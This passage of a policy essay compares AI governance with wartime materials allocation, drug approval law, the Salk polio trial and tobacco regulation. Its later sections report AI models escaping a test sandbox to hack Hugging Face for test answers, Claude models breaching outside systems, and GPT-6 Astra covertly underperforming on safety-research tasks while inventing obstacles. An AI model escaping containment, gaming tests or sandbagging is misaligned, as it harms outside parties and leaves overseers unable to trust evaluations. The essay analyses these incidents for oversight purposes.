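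| Aircraft | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 | 30 → 30 |
| Merchant ships | 60 → 48 | 5 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Army equipment | 60 → 42 | 20 → 14 | 10 → 7 |
| Total | 130 → 100 | 30 → 23 | 40 → 37 |
| Available supply | 100 | 23 | 40 |

There is enough aluminium here for everyone, but the Army still gets less than it asked for, because it could not use the rest. If an agency *i* asks for *r<sub>im</sub>* of metal *m* and receives *a<sub>im</sub>*, and its products need the metals in fixed proportions, the share of its programme that it can complete is

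$$x_i=\min_m\frac{a_{im}}{r_{im}}$$

A programme could produce only as much as its scarcest metal allowed, so extra aluminium would not help an Army programme that had only 70 per cent of the copper it needed. Cutting allocations of three metals therefore also cut demand for labour and for hundreds of other materials that nobody was rationing.

For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the mills expected to make 15.4 million. The War Production Board allotted 16.7 million, almost 9 per cent more than the expected output, possibly to keep pressure on the mills. Agencies exaggerated their needs because they expected a cut. The office that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers kept what amounted to two sets of books for the first two quarters.

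### Planning or a gold rush?

According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, the United States made almost 300,000 aircraft and 87,000 tanks between 1940 and 1945, and about 60 per cent of the Allies' combat munitions in 1944. National output roughly doubled in money terms between 1939 and 1944, partly because of inflation. Military spending rose from about 2 per cent of GDP in 1940 to about 40 per cent at its peak.

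Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no general acceleration in munitions output when the Controlled Materials Plan arrived, although for decades most historians had given the plan much of the credit. The journalist Eliot Janeway pointed out in 1951 that output had almost doubled between 1942, before the plan, and 1943, when it came in. But in the monthly figures that Landon-Lane and Rockoff examined, output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Using statistical tests, they found that growth in most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Agencies did not use all their allotments, which suggests the worst of the shortage was over. Nathan had warned in October 1942 that the plan would come too late to do much for the 1943 programme.

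The American mobilisation for the Second World War has been compared to the California gold rush, because the government offered a good price for munitions and companies and workers rushed to supply them. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the aluminium company, had been criticised for expanding too slowly, but it built quickly once the Defense Plant Corporation offered good profits at little risk. Its output tripled between 1941 and 1943. Workers were also available, since about 8 million Americans were unemployed in 1940. Much of the later gain in shipbuilding and aircraft production came from long production runs, in which workers got faster at building the same model.

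The timing of the boom is convincing evidence that the Controlled Materials Plan did not cause it, but much weaker evidence about the effect of government direction in general. The government created the opportunity for profit by promising to buy the output and paying for the plants. It also barred car companies from making cars after February 1942. That order, Pearl Harbor and a surge of new contracts all came within weeks of the acceleration that Landon-Lane and Rockoff found, so no statistical test can separate their effects. Their study also does not test the decision to cut the programme in late 1942, which may have prevented a great deal of waste. Profit and spare capacity probably explain most of the speed, while government decisions explain why so much of the output was weapons.

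### Prices, rations and the Truman Committee

So much military spending gave workers more money while the shops had less to sell. Congress authorised price controls in January 1942 and controls on wages and farm prices that October. The Office of Price Administration set maximum prices, but these alone would have let the first people in the queue buy everything. It therefore issued ration books, and shoppers needed both money and stamps to buy rationed goods. Rationing began with tyres and sugar, spread to petrol nationwide late in 1942, and covered shoes, meat and processed food by the spring of 1943. Volunteers on more than 5,000 local boards ran most of the rationing.

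Consumer prices rose about 11 per cent in 1942 but only about 4 per cent between April 1943, when Roosevelt ordered officials to hold the line on prices, and the end of the war. The official index makes the policy look more successful than it was, because it missed black-market prices and the quiet cuts in quality that some manufacturers made instead of charging more.

Truman's committee watched how the government spent the money. The Senate set it up in March 1941, nine months before the country entered the war, with a first budget of just \$15,000. Its members visited camps and factories, held public hearings and published reports that both parties signed. They exposed waste in the building of army camps, a steel company that faked its quality tests, and a Curtiss-Wright factory in Ohio that sold defective aircraft engines. They stayed out of military strategy, which gave generals less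 excuse to exclude them.

The committee worked because it could demand documents, and because senators from the president's own party were willing to embarrass his administration in wartime. It also supported civilian control of the economy when the Army tried to take it over, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the government's official history. Secrecy could still block its inquiries. In June 1943 Truman asked about a huge, unexplained project in Washington State, the plutonium works at Hanford, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter.

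### Censorship and internment

Wartime censorship was milder than it might have been. The Office of Censorship opened international mail and checked cables, but at home it relied on newspapers and radio stations to follow a voluntary code, which nearly all of them did. The WPB controlled paper, which officials could also have used to influence the press. The Army wanted Nelson to stop newspapers from wasting newsprint on comic strips. He refused because he thought a government able to ban comics for that reason would go on to ban cartoons and eventually opinions.

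The treatment of Japanese Americans was the worst abuse of emergency power at home. In February 1942 Roosevelt signed an order that allowed the Army to remove anyone it chose from military areas. The government sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast to inland camps, and about two-thirds of them were American citizens. Many lost their homes, farms and businesses. A federal commission reported in 1983 that it had found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by any of them. The case for military necessity looks weaker still because the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 people of Japanese descent in Hawaii, which was much closer to the fighting. People of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population there, and the islands' economy depended on their work.

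The democratic safeguards all failed. Congress made it a crime to disobey the removal orders, much of the press supported them, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld them by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States*. This fits Plümper and Neumayer's conclusion about famine that elected governments can safely mistreat a group too small to threaten them. The immigrant generation could not vote because the law barred them from citizenship. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded \$20,000 to each survivor.

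### Giving the powers back

Most of the controls ended quickly. The censors stopped work in August 1945, the day after Japan's surrender was announced, and the Controlled Materials Plan ended that September. The War Production Board closed in November and left a smaller agency to wind up its business. Congress had put an expiry date in the Second War Powers Act, so officials who wanted to keep their authority had to ask Congress to renew it. The government sold or leased many of its factories to private firms, and used the sale of its aluminium plants to give Alcoa its first serious American competitors.

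The wind-down was difficult. Nelson wanted to let some factories return to civilian work in 1944, when military orders were falling. The Army feared that this would draw workers away from munitions, and Roosevelt moved Nelson out of his job that summer. Price controls lapsed in mid-1946, came back in a weaker form and mostly disappeared by the end of the year. Prices rose by nearly a fifth in the twelve months after June 1946.

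After the Korean War began, Congress restored some of the powers through the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the president put military orders first and allocate materials. The government brought back a Controlled Materials Plan in July 1951, though Time reported that it would leave civilian producers to compete for whatever metal remained. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not given him that power. The priority system continued after the emergency, and GAO, the congressional audit office, later found that defence contractors with priority ratings suffered less than other firms during the shortages of 1973 and 1974.

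### Compute as a controlled material

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, resembles aluminium in 1942. Compute is scarce, officials can count it, few companies produce the best chips, and building a frontier model takes a great deal of it. A government could give each developer an allotment. It could then require chip makers and data centres to serve only customers with allotments and to report what they supplied, much as metal mills did under the Controlled Materials Plan.

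The United States has already taken a small step in this direction. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. The order only required information, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

An allotment of compute would be harder to enforce than one of metal. A factory used up its aluminium when it built a bomber, but a chip works for years, and its owner can switch it overnight from running a customer-service chatbot to training a dangerous model. Regulators would therefore have to monitor use as well as sales. Better training methods also let a developer get more from the same chips, so any fixed limit loosens over time. Companies in 1942 wanted allotments because the government was paying for the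 goods. AI developers buy their chips with private money, so an agency that restricted those chips would be taking away something the developers had already paid for.

### Would stopping AI crash the economy?

Adam Tooze objects to the wartime comparison because of that difference in finance. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that people reach for historical analogies partly because the stories they choose end well. He thinks the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project hides how much AI depends on debt, share prices and the hope of vast profits. He repeats Esteban Actis's point, made on social media, that stopping the bomb project in 1942 would hardly have affected the American economy, whereas stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring it down.

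The first half is clearly right. The Manhattan Project cost \$2 billion, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of GDP from 1942 to 1945, and because it was secret, no investor had bet on it. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that investment in AI infrastructure will total \$10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, about fifteen times the Manhattan Project's share.

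Share prices add to the danger. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute calculates that if American shares fell to near their usual level relative to profits, households would lose about \$10 trillion of their \$40 trillion in shares. A common rule of thumb is that people cut their yearly spending by three to five cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. That would reduce consumer spending by \$300 billion to \$500 billion, or somewhat more than 1 per cent of GDP, before counting the lost investment. Some of the investment goes on imported chips, so losing it would reduce American output by less than the full 3.6 per cent. Even so, a sudden and complete halt to investment could easily cause a recession.

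The United States has wound down something far larger, its spending on the Second World War, so size alone does not settle the matter. Military spending fell from about 40 per cent of GDP to a small fraction of that within two years of victory. Measured output dropped by more than a tenth in 1946, but unemployment stayed near 4 per cent and no financial crisis followed. Families had savings to spend and years of shortages to make up for. The government had also taken on most of the losses. It owned many of the factories, and a 1944 law let it quickly compensate companies whose contracts it cancelled. Banks that held war bonds could be repaid even if nobody bought another tank, but many of the loans behind data centres will be repaid only if people buy a great deal of AI.

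A government could also halt only part of the boom. Most restrictions that safety researchers propose would apply to training the most capable new models, so data centres could keep running existing models for customers. Investors would probably still mark down companies whose value depends on the next model, so even a narrow pause would cause some losses. Tooze's argument is strongest as an account of political motives. Politicians who expect a pause to damage pensions and jobs will put it off, and each further year of investment gives them more reason to delay. Deciding in advance who will bear the losses, as Congress did in 1944, would help a government keep the option of ordering a pause later.

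### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has so far used its strongest legal power against an AI company to get fewer restrictions on a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any limits, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep Claude out of military systems and the work of its contractors.

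The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts have upheld only one of the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the other was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave could itself be a security risk.

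On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a risk and leaving contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

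Each side has a reasonable principle. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country, so officials can fairly object to a supplier that wants a say in military operations. But the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor without calling Anthropic a danger. In 1942 Nelson could force a manufacturer to accept an order, though he rarely needed to because most companies wanted the work. The Pentagon's power over Anthropic is to exclude it. Exclusion hurts a company more the more its business depends on the government and its contractors, but it gives officials no control over how the company trains its next model.

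## Testing before release, and rules made after accidents

A government has more influence over how a company makes a product if the company needs permission to sell it. Under *approval regulation*, nobody may sell or release a product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. The United States built its system in two main steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a disaster.

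### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without government approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policed what companies claimed about their ingredients, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee firm, the S. E. Massengill Company, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and the medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children.

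The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made, and those six gallons caused all the deaths. The agency's legal ground for seizing the rest was that the drug was mislabeled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no clear authority to act.

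A bill to replace the old law had already spent five years in Congress, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. The two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had stalled (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The deaths led Congress to move the bill forward and strengthen its sections on drugs. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings.

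The new law required a company to prove that a new drug was safe before releasing it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this began to turn the FDA from a policing agency into one that evaluated drugs. The company had to submit its safety tests, ingredients and method of manufacture, but it did not have to show that the drug worked. It could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

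### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs.

Few of the children born with defects caused by thalidomide were American, because of the 1938 law and Frances Kelsey, a determined reviewer at the FDA. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. After a British doctor reported nerve damage in patients, she also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, when the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the birth defects, and Merrell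 gave up its application a few months later.

However, the law barely covered experimental use. Merrell had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called research, and many of the doctors kept no proper records. At least 17 American children were born with defects.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble when the Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a version of the bill that October. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked as claimed. They also needed the FDA's approval before they could start selling it, whereas previously they could go ahead if the FDA did not object. Companies also had to report side effects, and researchers had to get patients' consent in most cases.

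The new rules only partly matched the accident. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so an effectiveness test would not have stopped it. The rules on research did address the gap that had let it reach American patients. In both 1938 and 1962, reformers had already drafted a law for wider reasons, and the accident won it the votes to pass. A country with no bill ready might waste the few months when the public is paying attention.

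Requiring approval can also keep useful drugs off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little gain in their quality. Other researchers thought he had attributed too much of the decline to the law, since the number was already falling before 1962 and fell in other countries too. But some patients surely waited longer for medicines that would have helped them. People are more likely to blame a regulator for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

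### Why the Salk trial needed so many children

Reliable approval depends on good evidence, which can require a very large trial. Jonas Salk made his polio vaccine from virus killed with formaldehyde. In 1954 the charity that had funded much of his research tested the vaccine on American schoolchildren, using two trial designs.

In some areas, second-graders whose parents agreed received the vaccine, and researchers compared them with all the first- and third-graders, who got no injection. In other areas, children in all three grades whose parents agreed randomly received either the vaccine or a placebo injection of salt solution, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which. *Fool's-gold science* describes a randomised trial of nearly two million children, but only about 400,000 were in the randomised comparison. The table leaves out a small number who did not complete their injections.

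| Group | Children | Polio cases | Cases per 100,000 | Paralytic cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Placebo areas** | | | | |
| Vaccine | 200,745 | 57 | 28 | 16 |
| Placebo | 201,229 | 142 | 71 | 57 |
| No injection | 338,778 | 157 | 46 | 36 |
| **Other areas** | | | | |
| Vaccine, second grade | 221,998 | 56 | 25 | 17 |
| First and third grades | 725,173 | 391 | 54 | 46 |
| No injection, second grade | 123,605 | 54 | 44 | 35 |

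In the placebo areas, the vaccine cut polio by 60 per cent and paralytic polio by 71 per cent. Thomas Francis, who led the evaluation, estimated protection against paralysis at 80 to 90 per cent, using narrower groups of cases, such as laboratory-confirmed ones.

Children who got the placebo had more polio than those whose parents had refused to take part. Better-off families were more likely to agree, and their children tended to live in cleaner homes. Fewer of these children had therefore caught the virus as babies, when their mothers' antibodies would have kept the infection mild while they developed their own immunity. The simpler design compared these higher-risk volunteers with whole grades of children, including those whose parents would have refused. It therefore understated the vaccine's benefit, showing only a 53 per cent reduction in polio. Doctors there also knew which children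 had been offered the vaccine, which could have influenced doubtful diagnoses.

Polio was frightening but rare. To see why that required a huge trial, suppose two groups of equal size have *c<sub>p</sub>* cases on placebo and *c<sub>v</sub>* on vaccine. If the vaccine did nothing, the gap between them would usually be no larger than about twice the square root of the total, so a useful measure of the evidence is

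$$z=\frac{c_p-c_v}{\sqrt{c_p+c_v}}$$

A value above 2 is hard to put down to luck. At the rates found in 1954, trials of different sizes would have produced the following results on average:

| Children in each group | Cases on placebo | Cases on vaccine | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 44,000 | 31 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 201,000 (the actual trial) | 142 | 57 | 6.0 |

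With 1,000 children in each group, there would have been a 37 per cent chance that no child in either group caught polio. A trial would have needed about 44,000 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the vaccine's benefit. The planners chose a much larger trial because they could not know how bad the 1954 season would be and also wanted reliable results for paralysis.

### The Cutter incident

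Francis announced the results on 12 April 1955, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories in California. The paralysis often began in the injected arm.

The trial had shown that carefully made vaccine worked, but it could not show that every company would make it carefully. Salk assumed that formaldehyde destroyed a constant share of the remaining virus each hour. If *N*<sub>0</sub> is the amount at the start and *k* the rate of destruction, the amount left after *t* hours is

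$$N(t)=N_0e^{-kt}$$

Manufacturers could measure the early part of this curve and calculate how long to continue until almost no live virus was left. At Cutter, clumps of virus and cell debris shielded some of the virus, so it died more slowly than the formula predicted. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the Swedish researcher Sven Gard had already presented evidence against Salk's procedure, and that Salk did not make the changes Gard wanted.

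The safety tests also examined too little vaccine. Suppose ten litres contain one live virus particle on average. A test of one litre would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but the ten litres would fill 10,000 one-millilitre doses, one of which could paralyse a child.

Cutter had found live virus in several earlier batches and thrown them away without telling the government, because the rules for commercial production did not require it to. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys, but her superiors did not act. The government had too few regulators to check every batch and relied on the manufacturers' tests.

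Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who wrote a history of the incident, counted 120,000 doses from batches that contained live virus. The doses permanently paralysed 51 of the children who received them and killed five. Vaccinated children also passed the virus to family and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing five more.

The government responded quickly. At its request, Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, a day or two after the first reports reached Washington. Federal epidemiologists set up a national polio surveillance unit the next day. On 7 May the Surgeon General suspended the entire vaccination programme while officials inspected the manufacturers. The programme restarted later that month.

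Officials then required extra filtration, larger test samples and records of every batch, including those that failed. They also expanded the small laboratory responsible for vaccines into a division of the National Institutes of Health. In 1958, a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay damages, because the vaccine it sold was not what it had promised.

Trust and vaccination rates fell for a time, but the programme survived. The United States had about 29,000 polio cases in 1955 and about 5,500 in 1957, a fall that *Global Disparities in Access to Vaccine Clinical Trials* credits to the vaccine. But the system was not fully open, because the report on 37 polio cases linked to vaccine from another manufacturer, Wyeth, stayed confidential.

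### Tobacco

The evidence against cigarettes was already strong in 1950, when several research teams published studies of lung cancer patients. In one, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 British men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only two of the cancer patients had never smoked, against 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. A study that followed British doctors soon produced similar evidence.

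American tobacco companies answered in January 1954 with advertisements in hundreds of newspapers. They promised to pay for research and said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. For decades they funded scientists and publicised any finding that left room for doubt, which a tobacco executive called "our product" in 1969.

The US Surgeon General's report on smoking came out in 1964, and a mild warning appeared on cigarette packets in 1966. Cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in 1971. The FDA gained authority over tobacco only in 2009. Smoking fell from 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to about 12 per cent in the early 2020s, but a later Surgeon General estimated that it had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report.

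Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within days and inspectors could trace every bottle, whereas cigarettes took decades to kill and nobody could say which lung cancers would have happened anyway. By the time the evidence arrived, tobacco also had tens of millions of customers, supported farmers in several states and brought in a large tax income. Gradual harms from AI, such as damage to people's skills or relationships, could easily follow the same pattern, because so many people already use AI.

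A law can also protect an industry. The Act that put warnings on American cigarette packets barred states from requiring stronger ones, which suited the companies. The AI industry's support for regulation deserves scrutiny for the same reason. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI wrote to congressional offices in September 2026 urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". The company may well mean it, but the law's effect would depend on what it required and whether states could go further.

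### Licensing AI without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models while saying it would not license them. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government testing, in a section that explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but directed officials to build a benchmark for dangerous abilities, which such a regulator would need.

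Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. By 8 July the administration had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law that authorizes it.

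Several critics objected to the way the administration did this:

- Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval, including the administration itself.
- The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who stand between a company and its revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may say.
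- The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly favour political allies, or a company in which his family had invested.
- RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) expects release limits to slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

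The complaints about secrecy and favouritism are serious, but they are reasons to write the approval process into law. A drug company can read in advance what the FDA requires and go to court if the agency refuses approval. The objection about China would apply to any slow approval system, however open.

A shortage of staff and tools at the testing agency would limit even a well-written law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release is binding only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. In 1955 the government's vaccine laboratory had legal powers but too few people to use them well.

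Developers would also have to agree with regulators on what counts as proof. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no dangerous failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, they need about three million clean trials. A computer can run three million tasks far more cheaply than medical researchers can recruit three million children. But the calculation works only if the test tasks resemble what users ask for. Even with a failure rate below one in a million, a model that handled 100 million tasks a day could fail up to 100 times a day.

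### The agents that left their tests

The closest AI has come to an Elixir Sulfanilamide was in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that normally stop the models from writing attack code and put the models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the models escaped and, on 11 July, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test and reached the database that held them.

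Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days later. On 16 July it disclosed the attack and reported it to the police, without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI identified the source as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model. The attackers stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic then checked the records of its own tests and found three incidents. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one Claude model had got into another organisation's production database, a second had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident that its review had missed, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident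 missed in earlier review*.

The known damage was tiny compared with that of any of the medical disasters. But these were real accidents that harmed outside organisations, and the companies that caused them did not notice at least some of them for weeks or longer. The public learned of Anthropic's cases only because the company looked for them and published what it found. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory reporting, with power to investigate. Cutter's discarded batches and Wyeth's confidential report support that view.

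A rule requiring approval only before public release would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during a test inside the company. The administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch by 8 July, three days before the break-in.

### What followed

Two bills appeared in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). It would also allow the government to order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

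The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, required independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Its sponsors took it from a 269-page draft that was already about seven weeks old, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. As in 1937 and 1962, lawmakers had text ready when the accident came. The bill would have set one national standard to avoid what its sponsors called a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

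By December Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who tests models | What a developer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
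| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, before internal as well as public use |

The MONITOR Act is closest to the 1962 drug law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), its sponsor cites developers losing control of AI agents and Congress's failure to regulate social media. The SAFE AI Act goes further by covering models that a company uses only internally, so it comes closer to addressing what went wrong in July. It would also make developers liable when their models did unintended harm to outsiders, much as the jury made Cutter pay without finding it negligent, and would let CAISI limit how fast a model's abilities grow.

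The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but its weakness is that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. It has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and none of the three proposals is law. The 1938 Act passed eight months after the deaths, so five months without a law does not mean that the process has stalled as it did with tobacco.

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act does not require the Commission to approve each model before release. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations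 of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the July tests. If they are right, the Act has a gap like the one that let Merrell hand out thalidomide.

The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's promises. These had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that January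 date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Outside auditors could find problems that a company has missed or would rather not publicise. But under the Accord, each company hires its own auditors, and no law requires it to act on what they find. In 1955, Cutter's customers similarly relied on the company, which ran most of the tests on its own vaccine.

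### When a model can tell that it is a test

The Salk trial kept children and doctors from knowing which children had received the vaccine, because people who know may behave or judge differently. Unlike a vaccine, an AI model processes the content of the test and could respond differently if that content revealed what was being measured, so testers may need to keep that information out of it.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on coding tasks when they looked like safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but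 the company did not find the exact cause.

A safety test can also mislead in the opposite direction if a model behaves better because it recognises the test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested.

Testers can make artificial tasks harder to tell from real ones, or vary the stated purpose and compare the results, as OpenAI did. They can also monitor the model after release, as the 1962 amendments required drug companies to report side effects. None of these methods is as dependable as a coded salt-water placebo.

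### Accidents that leave time to learn

Medical regulation improved after accidents because the accidents were small enough for the country to recover and change its rules. Inspectors could collect the remaining elixir. Most American families escaped thalidomide partly because Europeans had taken it first. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. A model that helped someone release a new pathogen might also cause far more harm than the elixir did.

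A simple model shows how much the speed of the response matters. Suppose small accidents happen at an average rate of *s* a year and catastrophes at a rate of *c*, independently of each other. The government starts writing rules after the first small accident, and the rules take *T* years to come into force and then work perfectly. The chance of a catastrophe before that is

$$P=1-\frac{s}{s+c}\,e^{-cT}$$

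Suppose there were, on average, one small accident a year and one catastrophe every ten years, figures chosen only for illustration. If rules came into force immediately after the first small accident, the chance of a catastrophe happening before them would be 9 per cent. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act would raise it to 22 per cent, not counting the time Congress needs to pass the bill. The chance would be higher still if *c*, the rate of catastrophes, rose as models became more capable.

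Emergency powers can protect people during part of that wait if the danger is visible and officials can still stop it. They would have been enough for Cutter's vaccine, because it came in labelled vials that doctors could stop using. Rules for an accident that nobody could stop once it began would have to be in force before it happened.

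## Acting before the evidence is in

A government that makes rules before a disaster has to act on incomplete evidence. Waiting for better evidence also has a cost, which is easiest to calculate for an epidemic. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by

$$2^{t/d}$$

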